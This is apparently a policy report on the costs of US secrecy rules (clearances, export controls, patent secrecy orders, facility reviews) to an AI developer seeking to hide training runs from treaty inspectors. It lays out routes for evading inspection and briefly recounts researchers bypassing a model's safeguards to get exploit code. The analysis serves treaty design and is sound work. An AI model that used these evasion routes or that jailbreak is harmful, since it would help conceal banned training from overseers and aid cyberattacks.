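For each class, officials filled in missing answers using answers from similar facilities, removed outliers, and multiplied the average by the number of facilities. About 80% of the facilities they approached took part, and around 70% gave usable answers. For a later version of the survey, in its *Industry Cost Collection Report*, the Department of Defense planned for about 1,150 respondents in 2020 and allowed half an hour for each. The department publishes only the combined total.

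ISOO's *2017 Report to the President* put that total at $1.49 billion for fiscal 2017, almost 17% more than the year before. Kyzer reported $1.19 billion for 2012. The $1.49 billion figure is the latest found for this report, though one may exist for the years between 2017 and 2024. ISOO's report for fiscal 2024 gives no industry total in its section on costs.

Dividing $1.49 billion by 3,888 facilities gives an average of about $383,000 each, but that is a poor guide to what a typical facility spends. Class D makes up 87% of the total, and many of its members may be small offices that spend far less. If Class D facilities averaged $100,000, the other 513 would have to average more than $2.2 million to reach the same total. The $100,000 is invented, because the department does not publish averages by class, but the example shows how much a minority of large sites can raise the overall average.

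The average has other problems as a guide to what Larkfield would pay. It is a figure per site, and a company may have several sites. It excludes cleared facilities that store no classified material. It is also nine years old, and few of the facilities surveyed can have resembled a modern AI data center. Neither question covered how much the government reimbursed, so the total is not the net cost to companies of doing classified work.

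Even allowing for all these faults, the costs are small compared with a frontier developer's revenue. Suppose Larkfield takes in $10 billion a year, a cautious figure for a leading developer in 2026. The average facility's cost would be about 0.004% of that. If Larkfield's site cost a hundred times the average, it would cost $38 million, or about 0.4% of revenue. Spending on that scale might deter a start-up, but it would hardly affect a large developer's decision.

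The comparison leaves out the cost of chips. If Larkfield could not use one cluster for both classified and unclassified work and had to buy a second large one, the hardware could easily cost more than all the security. The locked-room plan avoids this expense too, since a small contract to process intelligence data needs only a modest number of chips.

### Whether AI reduces the number of people to clear

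AI systems now do a growing share of the coding and experiments at AI companies. If they can do the same inside a classified enclave, a company might need fewer cleared staff for the same amount of secret work. This is an inference, as no known study has tested it.

An AI agent that works on classified data does not need a personnel clearance, but the government has to approve the computer system it runs on. DCSA told NISPPAC that assessing and authorizing a classified system takes 64 days on average. If five engineers supervising agents could do work that once took fifty, Larkfield would have to find and clear only five people.

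Automation would weaken the deterrent most where it is now strongest, which is in classifying a frontier model. That is unattractive today partly because so many people work on the model. If a small cleared team could run the whole project, the company could move its most important research behind the secrecy rules without clearing most of its researchers. Automation would change little for the locked-room plan, which never needed many cleared staff.

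The number of cleared staff could fall only so far, because someone with a clearance still has to maintain the machines, check what the agents produce and answer to the government for mistakes. The agents also need enough chips inside the enclave, and moving its best model and a large cluster there costs a company much more than a few clearances.

A small team is also more vulnerable to departures. If one of five supervisors leaves, Larkfield loses a fifth of its cleared staff and may wait eight months for a replacement it has to vet from scratch. Contractors have complained to NISPPAC (2024) that agencies do not always let them replace a departing employee one for one when the clearance is not tied to a particular contract.

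Automation may also speed up vetting. The government already uses software to decide simpler cases, which gets people to work weeks sooner, according to the Performance Accountability Council. None of this helps Larkfield if the two or three people who best understand its training system are not US citizens.

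## Limits on foreign employees and users

Under Executive Order 12968, the US government gives personnel clearances only to US citizens, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*. An engineer with a green card cannot get one, even after ten years at Larkfield.

Naturalized Americans can apply for a security clearance wherever they were born, whether in Shanghai or elsewhere, because the Code of Federal Regulations lists naturalization certificates among the documents that prove citizenship. Contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that might involve classified information.

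### The exception for rare skills

DCSA can grant a non-citizen a limited access authorization, an exception that allows access to some classified information without a clearance. It can do so only if the person has unusual skills urgently needed for a specific government contract and no American who has or could get a clearance is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request.

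The exception excludes Top Secret material, intelligence information, nuclear weapons data, the codes and equipment that protect government communications, and anything that officials have not agreed to release to the person's home country. Suppose the best engineer on Larkfield's training system is Canadian. She might get permission to work on the Defense Department's supply routes if the material were Secret and releasable to Canada, but she could not work on the copy of Larkfield's model that the company trains on intelligence reports.

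The paperwork would discourage many companies from trying. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, Larkfield would first need a written decision from a disclosure official, or an export license from the State Department. The official responsible for the contract would have to endorse the application. Larkfield would also need an approved technology control plan setting out the badges, escorts and separate work areas that keep non-citizens away from everything else.

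The engineer would then go through the same investigation as an applicant for Top Secret, although she could not see anything above Secret. Non-citizens cannot get interim access, so she could not do classified work until her access was approved. Her permission would end with the project, and DCSA would treat any access outside its scope as a compromise of classified information.

A President could probably loosen the citizenship rule without Congress, since it rests on an executive order. But a government that wanted to hide Larkfield's work would have little reason to loosen it, because letting in more foreign engineers would make leaks to other governments more likely.

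### Export rules are separate and looser

A company can face limits on foreign employees without doing any classified work. US export controls restrict some unclassified technology, and they apply inside the country as well as at the border. If Larkfield shows controlled chip designs to a Brazilian engineer in Seattle, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, which lawyers call a deemed export.

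The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, explains the rules in *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). A company needs a license to share technology with a foreign employee only if it would need one to send the same technology to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the United States, refugees, and people with asylum are exempt.

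BIS requires a separate application for each person, with a passport, a visa, a full résumé, details of any military service and a description of the work. Its policy is to approve the application if the company accepts conditions such as a yearly report on the employee's status, unless BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong users. An employer with fifty affected engineers would have to file fifty applications, but it could reasonably expect to keep many of those engineers on the job.

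Until June 2026, these rules hardly affected ordinary work on AI models. The Biden administration had planned a control category for model weights, the numbers, learned in training, that make up a working model. BIS rescinded that rule in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. So Larkfield's foreign engineers could normally train its commercial model without a license.

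### How many researchers the rules would affect

No frontier AI developer is known to publish the share of its researchers who are not US citizens. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors that immigration limits could hold back its technical hiring and that its public statements on AI policy could expose employees to visa measures. But the filing gives no staff count, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026).

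The available figures do not show how many AI company employees are foreign citizens. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, traced a set of Chinese-origin AI researchers who had worked at US institutions six years earlier. Of the 87 who were still at US institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of the company researchers worked for one of the seven largest technology firms. The study shows that Chinese-origin researchers tend to stay, but not how many of the 87 are still Chinese citizens, since people who have lived in a country for six years or more have had time to change their status.

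The same research found signs that fewer talented Chinese researchers now come to the United States, though the data are limited. If that continues, a citizenship rule might gradually become less of a burden on American developers, because they would have fewer recent arrivals to exclude.

Visa records come closer to measuring citizenship. Meta received approvals for around 6,300 H-1B visas in 2025, second only to Amazon, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). These visas let companies hire skilled foreign workers, who are not citizens. But the figure covers the whole company, and most of Meta's engineers do not build frontier models. It also leaves out green-card holders and people on other visas.

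*Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 25 (60%) of the 42 US companies on Forbes magazine's list of 50 top AI start-ups. The list leaves out large established companies such as Google, and we can't infer the staff's citizenship from a founder's birthplace.

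An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Say Larkfield has 200 researchers on its main model:

| Group | Researchers | Eligible for a clearance? | Exempt from deemed-export rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens born in the US | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Citizens born abroad | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent residents | 35 | No | Yes |
| People on temporary visas | 45 | No | No |

Sixty percent of the team would count as foreign in a survey of birthplace. The citizenship rule for clearances would exclude 40%. Export rules would affect at most 22.5%, and fewer if some of those 45 people came from countries to which Larkfield could send the technology without a license. Statistics about immigrants can therefore easily overstate the burden of secrecy, and visa counts can understate it.

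For the deterrence argument, the average may matter less than which employees are non-citizens. Losing 40% of a team would hurt Larkfield badly if that group included the people who designed the training system, and less if it consisted of recent hires the company could replace.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government once applied a nationality rule to a developer's most capable models, although no secrecy was involved. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners who used it to defend software.

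Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do the same.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded with a letter on June 12. He ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported these terms from a copy that Bloomberg had seen. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

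The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its older models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

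Anthropic's business customers had trouble identifying foreign users too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised them to look beyond the people who logged in directly. A foreign contractor might reach a restricted model through a coding tool or an automated agent that passed requests along, without anyone noticing the connection.

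The order may have affected fewer employees than the news reports suggested. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote that it covered the company's non-citizen staff. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick relied on the export rules' definition of a foreign person, which excludes permanent residents. If so, permanent residents at Anthropic could have kept working on the models. They could not have done so if the government had classified the models.

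Lawyers also doubted that Commerce had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies had relied on for the view that using software over the internet is not an export. A customer sees a model's answers but not its weights or code. The case for restricting employees was stronger, because an engineer who handles the weights probably does receive the technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the order set aside.

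Commerce acted without a formal review by other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore shut foreigners out of a commercial model within hours, while a single limited access authorization needs several approvals and a full investigation.

The government withdrew the license requirement in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick dropped it on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On June 30 he lifted the requirement for both models, writing to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license even for deemed exports (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable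 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned to approved American organizations first, while Anthropic and the government discussed access for others.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to help test them, computing power for government research, and prompt warnings about serious flaws. Anthropic presented these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and did not call them conditions for lifting the order. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of June 26 had already cited the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases.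 The commitments at least helped Anthropic get its models back.

The episode is good evidence that a nationality rule on a widely used model can make a company lose far more than its foreign users. Anthropic also lost its American users, because it could not distinguish them from foreign ones. Nobody has published a reliable figure for what this cost the company, but customers could switch to its older models, so it lost less than a company with only one product would have.

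The sudden shutdown is weaker evidence about companies that seek secrecy, because Anthropic did not choose the restriction and had no time to prepare for it. If Larkfield expected officials to classify its main model, it could check its customers' nationalities in advance, move foreign engineers to other work and train their replacements. The shutdown therefore probably exaggerates the short-term burden on a company that plans ahead.

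A permanent ban could do more harm than the episode suggests, because the order lasted only 18 days and few engineers would resign over an interruption that short. Kahn reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted the order would drive many Chinese-born researchers back to China, but there is no known evidence that it did. Foreign researchers would have a much better reason to leave if the ban were permanent, and foreign customers might leave too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that the cut-off strengthened the case in other countries for building their own models or using open Chinese ones.

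Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees work on Mythos 5 with one letter, two weeks after he had shut them out. A government that wanted to help a company could lift an export restriction on its staff just as quickly. The rules on classified information have no similar exemption for a whole workforce, so the citizenship rule would be a more dependable deterrent than an export restriction, provided that the company's important work was classified.

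### One project or the main model

That depends on how much of the company's work officials classify. If Larkfield needs a dozen cleared people for its locked room, it can look for them among the 120 citizens on its invented team of 200 researchers, or hire them from outside. The 80 foreign researchers can keep working on the commercial model. Larkfield loses nothing by keeping its best Canadian engineer out of the room, because the small intelligence job does not need her. A later section covers how companies keep such teams apart.

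If officials classified the main model, all 80 would have to leave the project. Limited access authorizations could not keep them on it, since these are granted to rare individuals for specific contracts, not to two-fifths of a research team. Larkfield would have to rebuild the team from citizens who could pass the vetting, while its competitors hired worldwide. The engineers who left would take their knowledge of the model with them, perhaps to one of those competitors. Classification might therefore add little secrecy, because 80 people without clearances would already know how the model worked.

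The citizenship rule therefore strongly deters a company from classifying a frontier model but does little to deter it from setting up a small secret project alongside the model. The small project may be all the company needs to keep inspectors out. If officials exempt the whole building from inspection because one room is classified, foreign engineers could keep working on commercial training elsewhere in the building, even on a run that broke the treaty, without violating clearance rules.

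Larkfield might still keep some of its foreign employees away from a forbidden run. Anyone working on the run could report it, and an engineer with a life and family in another treaty country might have more reason to. But this would be Larkfield's own precaution against being caught, and it could choose a few people it trusted, regardless of nationality.

The burden would return if Larkfield wanted more protection than an excluded building could give. Inspectors might still be able to request training code from the company's offices or interview its researchers elsewhere. To block that, Larkfield would need officials to classify the code itself. Its foreign engineers, who use the same code to build the commercial product, would then lose access to it too.

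## Limits on publishing research and selling products

If officials classified Larkfield's training code, the company would have to keep it from customers, investors, outside researchers and its own foreign engineers. Milder limits on what a company can say begin earlier, when it signs a sensitive contract. The burden depends on whether the secret is the customer's data, a copy of the company's model, or the model it sells to everyone.

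### Review before publication

A military contractor often needs permission to publish information that is not secret. DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a clause in the Defense Department's contracting rules, bars a contractor from releasing unclassified information about the contract or any related program to anyone outside its organization. The contractor can release the information if the contracting officer approves in writing, if it is already public, or if officials have agreed in writing that the project is fundamental research involving no protected defense information. A contractor seeking the officer's approval must ask at least 10 business days before the release, and the clause sets no deadline for the answer.

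This clause can apply even when the contract is unclassified. Under DFARS's *Additional contract clauses*, officials include it whenever the contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be sensitive and unsuitable for release.

Companies with classified contracts face a similar review under the NISPOM. The review, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, extends to sales brochures and reports to stockholders. A company can normally announce that it has won a contract, describe the work in general terms and give the total price, unless the price would reveal how much effort is going into a sensitive research area. The company needs approval to publish even declassified information.

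For Larkfield, these reviews would be more of a nuisance than a serious loss. It would need permission to publish a paper on adapting its model to military supply planning, even if the paper contained nothing secret, but not to publish a paper on its commercial model that was unrelated to the contract.

The rules on classified information itself are much stricter. A contractor cannot disclose it to the public, and can disclose it to a foreign person only if the contract provides for this and the responsible agency agrees in writing. A treaty inspector from another country would presumably count as a foreign person, so a company with something to hide might want its work classified.

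According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification*, a contractor's employees must also mark new material as classified if it incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information, or puts it in a new form. Officials can classify something a company originated outside a classified contract only if it meets the usual requirement of government interest and also incorporates classified information that the company had already received. If Larkfield's engineers invent a training method without using any classified information, they can normally publish it. The main exceptions are patent applications and nuclear technology.

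### Secrecy orders on patents

When an inventor applies for a US patent, the government can order the invention kept secret. The US patent office describes the procedure in a notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). If the head of an interested agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order. It then neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can keep renewing it. The applicant can petition to disclose the invention or to have the order lifted, but the patent office sends these petitions to the defense agency to decide.

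A secrecy order can stop most business involving an invention. The law firm Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* says that inventors may be unable to license the technology, sell it or raise money for it if doing so would reveal it to outsiders. Anyone who willfully breaks an order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation, but they must prove an actual loss, which is hard if they could never approach a customer. In *Constant v. United States*, a court accepted that lost financing and licensing could support a claim, but after trial it awarded the inventor nothing because the evidence of damage was speculative.

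Secrecy orders are rare. According to patent office figures in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 were in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and 94 of the new orders concerned classified information. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), gives a newer total of 6,543.

There was roughly one new secrecy order for every 1,300 patent applications in fiscal 2024. This is based on testimony to Congress by Squires (2026) that the patent office received about 475,233 applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before. Orders on private inventors, who have no government contract, are rarer still, with none in fiscal 2024 and, by Hansen's count, 18 in fiscal 2025. The published figures do not break the orders down by technology, so they do not show whether any cover AI.

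An AI company can avoid this risk by keeping its training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. If Larkfield wanted to avoid inspectors, it could instead apply for a patent on its training method and hope for a secrecy order, which would give it an official reason not to explain the method to foreigners. It would lose few sales, because its customers pay for the model's answers and never see the method.

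No company is known to have tried this, and it would probably fail. Larkfield would need an agency to judge the method dangerous, and even then the government could let inspectors see it.

### Private technology that became secret

The government can classify nuclear technology that it neither owns nor funded. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines Restricted Data as all data on atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, or on using that material to generate energy, except data that officials have declassified. If private researchers produce such data without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing whether it is classified. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities*, the Department of Energy must then publish a notice, which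 need not reveal details.

An AI company could come under this rule without meaning to. If Larkfield tested whether its model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, some of the model's answers might be Restricted Data. Larkfield would then have a reason to withhold the test records from inspectors.

The best-known private technology to become secret is SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers that Australian scientists developed in 1992. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reported that the Energy Department had classified parts of the process because the technology could help make weapons as well as reactor fuel. The owners did not contest the decision, which the newsletter called the first of its kind in more than twenty years. A later correction reported that current and former officials remembered two other private technologies that the government had considered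 classified.

The SILEX business continued despite secrecy. General Electric later licensed the process and agreed to pay royalties of up to 12%, according to Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation*. The project proceeded under American and Australian security rules, according to a company account, Newsfile's *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*. In 2016 Global Laser Enrichment, the venture developing SILEX in the United States, agreed to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the Energy Department as raw material.

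The company did have to accept official control over small matters. Jenny, in *Request for Approval of Disposal Method of Classified Matter*, asked two government agencies to approve how Global Laser Enrichment would dispose of some of its own equipment, and sent them pictures of it. But SILEX could only ever have had a few customers, in an industry that governments already regulated heavily. Secrecy would be a far greater burden for a company that sells to millions of people.

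The physicist Keith Brueckner led research at KMS Fusion, a Michigan company that hoped to build small reactors powered by laser fusion. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), he said that officials from the Atomic Energy Commission told him in 1969 that his work was classified and that he had to stop. The company appealed to the commission's leaders, who let it continue. Brueckner recalled a delay of only a few months and thought the officials had been fair, although Wellerstein notes that letters from the time suggest more conflict.

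Other effects lasted longer. Brueckner applied for one patent in 1970 and did not receive it until 1981. In 1972 scientists at a government laboratory published ideas that he had kept out of his own papers because they were classified. Parts of the field stayed secret until the Energy Department decided in December 1993 to declassify them, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

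Brueckner blamed the project's failure on physics rather than secrecy. The early calculations had underestimated the laser energy needed by a factor of about a thousand. Secrecy did not keep good people away either. His papers contain many letters from technical staff who wanted to join, and he rejected many of them. This is only one company from half a century ago, but it is evidence against the assumption that researchers will always avoid work they cannot publish.

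Neither company asked for secrecy, so these cases show how companies cope with classification, but not whether a company would choose it to escape inspectors.

### What Larkfield could still publish and sell

An AI company can combine its model with secret work in three main ways, and they leave it with very different amounts to sell:

| | Commercial model runs on a classified network | Copy trained on classified data | Main training run and weights classified |
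|---|---|---|---|
| Publish research | Yes, with review of anything about the contract | Yes for the original; secret findings from the copy stay secret | Only what officials approve |
| Sell abroad | Yes, within export rules | The original, yes; the copy only with written authorization | Only with written authorization |
| Release to the public | Yes | The original only | No |

A company loses almost no sales by running a commercial model on a classified network. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon used commercial frontier models on both classified and unclassified systems. It was replacing Anthropic's models because the company wanted to restrict some military uses, and about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other suppliers. One US official told Vincent about paying for Anthropic's Claude at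 home and doing in 20 minutes what would have taken four hours on government systems. Anthropic could therefore sell Claude to the public while the military still ran some of Anthropic's models on classified networks.

The model stays unclassified because it does not learn from the documents it reads, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. A question about troop movements and its answer may both be classified, but answering does not change the model's weights. Larkfield could not study those conversations to improve its product or advertise the details.

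A copy trained on classified data is different because its weights may contain secrets. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train such copies. According to The Decoder, training would take place in data centers accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. Officials first wanted to test how well the models performed on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

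The original article, quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, attributes the plan to a defense official who spoke on background and says the Pentagon did not comment. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* adds that the training would produce separate versions of the models for military use. No known public report confirms that the training has begun.

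The NISPOM does not mention model weights. But a model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data, so officials would have good reason to treat the copy as classified information. Larkfield could go on selling the original, which was not trained on the classified data. The Code of Federal Regulations would let it sell the copy to an ally's defense contractor, but only with the US government's approval. It could not use the copy's answers to train its commercial model unless someone first checked that they contained no classified information.

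When the contract ended, Larkfield would have to return whatever the government had supplied or ordered. It could normally keep copies for two years. To keep classified material longer, it would need the agency's permission, and one reason it could give is that the material would help its own research.

This arrangement could hide a very large training run. Larkfield could mix some intelligence reports into a huge amount of ordinary data and train a copy of its commercial model on the mixture for longer than it had trained the original. Officials would probably classify the result, even though nearly everything the model had learned came from unclassified sources. Larkfield would then have a secret model far better than the public one it was still selling.

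The shortage of suitable data centers makes this difficult for now. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that classified cloud services use physically separate data centers, and that companies cannot quickly convert commercial sites for classified work. Even with the money, the intelligence agencies would have faced a significant delay in installing Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in classified data centers. A treaty could also reduce the risk by limiting how much computation a company may use to adapt a model to classified data.

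If officials classified Larkfield's main training run and its weights, the company would have no new model to sell to the public. Officials could do this only if the government had commissioned the run or taken control of the model. Larkfield could keep selling its older models, but it would need approval to release the new weights or publish test results. It might also struggle to explain to investors what it had spent the money on.

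Larkfield could in principle still sell the model's answers if they contained no secrets. But someone would have to check each one before it left the classified system, which is impossible for a service with millions of users.

### Whether lost sales would stop a company

For a company that depends on public sales, this loss would be far larger than the cost of security. Suppose the new model would have brought in half of Larkfield's $10 billion in revenue next year. Classifying it would cost Larkfield up to $5 billion, more than 130 times the $38 million estimated earlier for an unusually expensive secure site. The loss would also last much longer than Anthropic's 18-day shutdown in June. Customers could use Larkfield's older models for a while but would leave as competitors released better ones.

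A developer that gives away its model weights to attract users would lose even more, because it could not release a classified model at all. A company that already sold mostly to the armed forces would lose little, and a large enough government contract might make up for the loss.

The $5 billion counts as a cost of secrecy only if Larkfield could otherwise have sold the model. Under a ban on large training runs, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, it could not openly sell a model from such a run whether or not officials classified it. Lost sales would therefore do least to deter a company that was hiding a banned run. They would deter companies more under a treaty that only required them to declare large runs, because a company that obeyed could sell its model freely.

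The deterrent is also weak if a model is worth more inside the company than on the market. Suppose Larkfield trains a model only for its own research, and this model helps its engineers launch the next commercial product three months early. If that product earns $5 billion a year, the extra three months are worth about $1.25 billion. Larkfield never meant to sell the research model, so it loses no sales by having it classified.

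These sums are invented, and no known study measures what an unreleased model is worth to its developer. Classification would certainly reduce that value, because only cleared employees could use the model and it would have to run on approved computers, probably with fewer or older chips. On Larkfield's invented team, two in five researchers could not use it.

The research model's commercial value would depend mostly on whether its discoveries could leave the secure room. If the agency's classification guide covered everything the model produced, Larkfield could not use a better training method in its commercial products, and the model would be worth little to the business. If the guide covered only the weights and the intelligence data, engineers could take the method out of the room and use it in the next public model. The publication rules would not stop them, because using an unclassified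 idea inside the company is not a release. A narrow guide would therefore let Larkfield keep the weights from inspectors and still profit from what the model discovered.

If officials excluded Larkfield's whole building from inspection, the company could train an oversized model there without any government data, use it to teach a smaller one, and sell the smaller one around the world as the product of a legal training run. Because the large model would be unclassified, the publication and patent rules would not restrict Larkfield.

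The product itself might expose Larkfield. If outside testers found that the smaller model was much better than its declared computation could explain, other states would have grounds to ask for an inspection. But Larkfield could reply that it had found a more efficient way to train. Developers often do, so the testers could not easily prove otherwise.

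## Government control over sites, systems and owners

If Larkfield sets up a locked room to keep treaty inspectors out, it must give American security officials access and tell them who owns the company and how much of its revenue comes from abroad. It also comes to rely on a customer that can do it a lot of harm if they have a dispute.

### What a cleared site must accept

Most of the duties are in the NISPOM rulebook, and they mainly affect the part of the business that does classified work. Larkfield would have to control who enters the room where that work is done and keep classified material in approved containers or areas. Anyone who sees the material would need a clearance and a work-related reason.

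Officials must approve a computer system before it can process classified data. Specialists at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) check the security controls the company has documented and continue to supervise the system after approval. Later changes that affect security may need a new approval. That would be a real inconvenience for engineers who change their training software every day, but would hardly matter for a few servers that sort intelligence reports.

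Larkfield would need a security officer to run all this and a senior official in charge of an insider-threat program, though one person can do both jobs. The program combines personnel, security and computer records to spot employees who might leak secrets, and the company has to monitor what people do on its classified systems. Some AI researchers would hate to work like this, but few of Larkfield's would have to, because the locked room would have only a dozen people in it.

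The company must also tell DCSA about lost or exposed secrets, suspicious approaches to its staff, and changes such as a new owner. If hackers break into an approved classified system, the Defense Department can ask to examine the equipment. Such an examination is probably the closest security officials would come to studying Larkfield's machines in detail, and it wouldn't extend to an ordinary commercial cluster.

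### How often officials check

DCSA checks compliance through security reviews, some in person and some remote. Defense Department guidance calls for one every 12 or 18 months, but the agency does not have the staff for that. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's April audit, *Industrial Security* (2026). It therefore reviewed at most 37% of the facilities that year. At that rate, it would review each one about every 2.7 years on average.

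The 37% is only a rough guide to what Larkfield could expect. In fiscal 2023, DCSA counted only 9,611 facilities as its own to review, and the 2025 reviews would be 48% of that number. About 5,000 of the 12,500 facilities keep no classified material on site, and a separate center with a small staff oversees them. Larkfield's room would hold classified material, so officials would probably visit it more often than the average facility.

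DCSA had 329 industrial security staff in the field in fiscal 2025, or one for every 38 facilities. In 2023 it told the Pentagon that it could do the required oversight for only 25% to 30% of cleared industry, and proposed adding more than 400 people. The Pentagon had not adopted any of its proposals by September 2025. DCSA is also testing a scheme that would give contractors' own employees more of the review work.

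The same audit counts 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025. A failure to follow the rules is a violation if it could reasonably lead to the loss or exposure of classified information. Contractors reported most of the 815, typically after classified information ended up on an unclassified computer system. DCSA had closed 576 by September 2025.

It also had 1,032 open vulnerabilities on record that month, meaning weaknesses that someone could exploit to reach classified information. Well over half concerned written procedures, staff training or decisions about who may see what, and only 111 concerned computer security.

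The true totals are probably higher, since DCSA can't find weaknesses at sites it hasn't reviewed. Its officials say they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for each year a review is late. DCSA gives companies a deadline to fix the vulnerabilities it finds and rarely withdraws a clearance. A company that carefully follows the security rules can operate under this system without much difficulty.

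### Security reviewers and treaty inspectors

One could argue that a company gains little by swapping foreign inspectors for American ones. But the two would be looking for different things:

| | DCSA security review | AI treaty inspection, as researchers have proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | US security officials | An international body or officials from other states, in some designs alongside Americans |
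| What they look for | Whether the company protects classified information | Whether chips, training runs and models match what was declared |
| What they cover at Larkfield | The locked room, its computers and its cleared staff | Every large cluster, and perhaps training code and staff |
| Who sees the findings | Larkfield, DCSA and the agencies it works for | The treaty body and, to some extent, other states |

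Suppose a DCSA reviewer visits Larkfield while a forbidden training run is under way on the commercial cluster next door. The reviewer checks the locks, the visitor records and the staff's training, and gives the company an excellent rating. The job doesn't require the reviewer to count chips or work out how much computing they have done. Even a reviewer who had questions about the cluster would have no duty to tell a treaty body unless the United States created that duty.

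DCSA's findings are not widely shared either. The military departments told GAO that their limited access to DCSA's records makes it hard to tell whether contractors on their own classified projects comply with the rules, and a foreign government would have much less access.

Domestic reviewers might still deter a company that was deceiving its own government as well as the treaty body. With classified work, the company would have more officials in the building, more records for them to read and more employees who talk to them regularly. A company would have much less to fear from these reviewers if its government knew about the training run or didn't want to know.

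States could try to fix this by having cleared American officials do the treaty's checks at excluded sites and report only whether each site passed. Other states would then have to trust Americans to report American cheating, which is roughly the problem inspections are meant to solve. DCSA would also need many more people, with quite different skills.

### Foreign investors and customers

Officials take an interest in the whole company when they review its foreign ties, which it discloses on a questionnaire called Standard Form 328. The government revises the form from time to time, but under its long-standing thresholds a company must answer yes if:

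- a foreign person owns 5% or more of any class of its shares;
- it gets 5% or more of its revenue or net income from a single foreign person, or 30% or more from foreign persons in total;
- it owns 10% or more of a foreign business.

Other questions have no percentage threshold. For example, the company has to disclose any directors or senior managers who are not US citizens, and any debts to foreign lenders.

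A yes answer leads to a closer review rather than a ban. The NISPOM says foreign investment can be important to American industry and states an intention to allow it where national security permits. DCSA considers which country the money comes from, whether a foreign government is behind it, and how sensitive the classified work is. For example, a Japanese pension fund and a Chinese state company could each hold 6% and be treated very differently.

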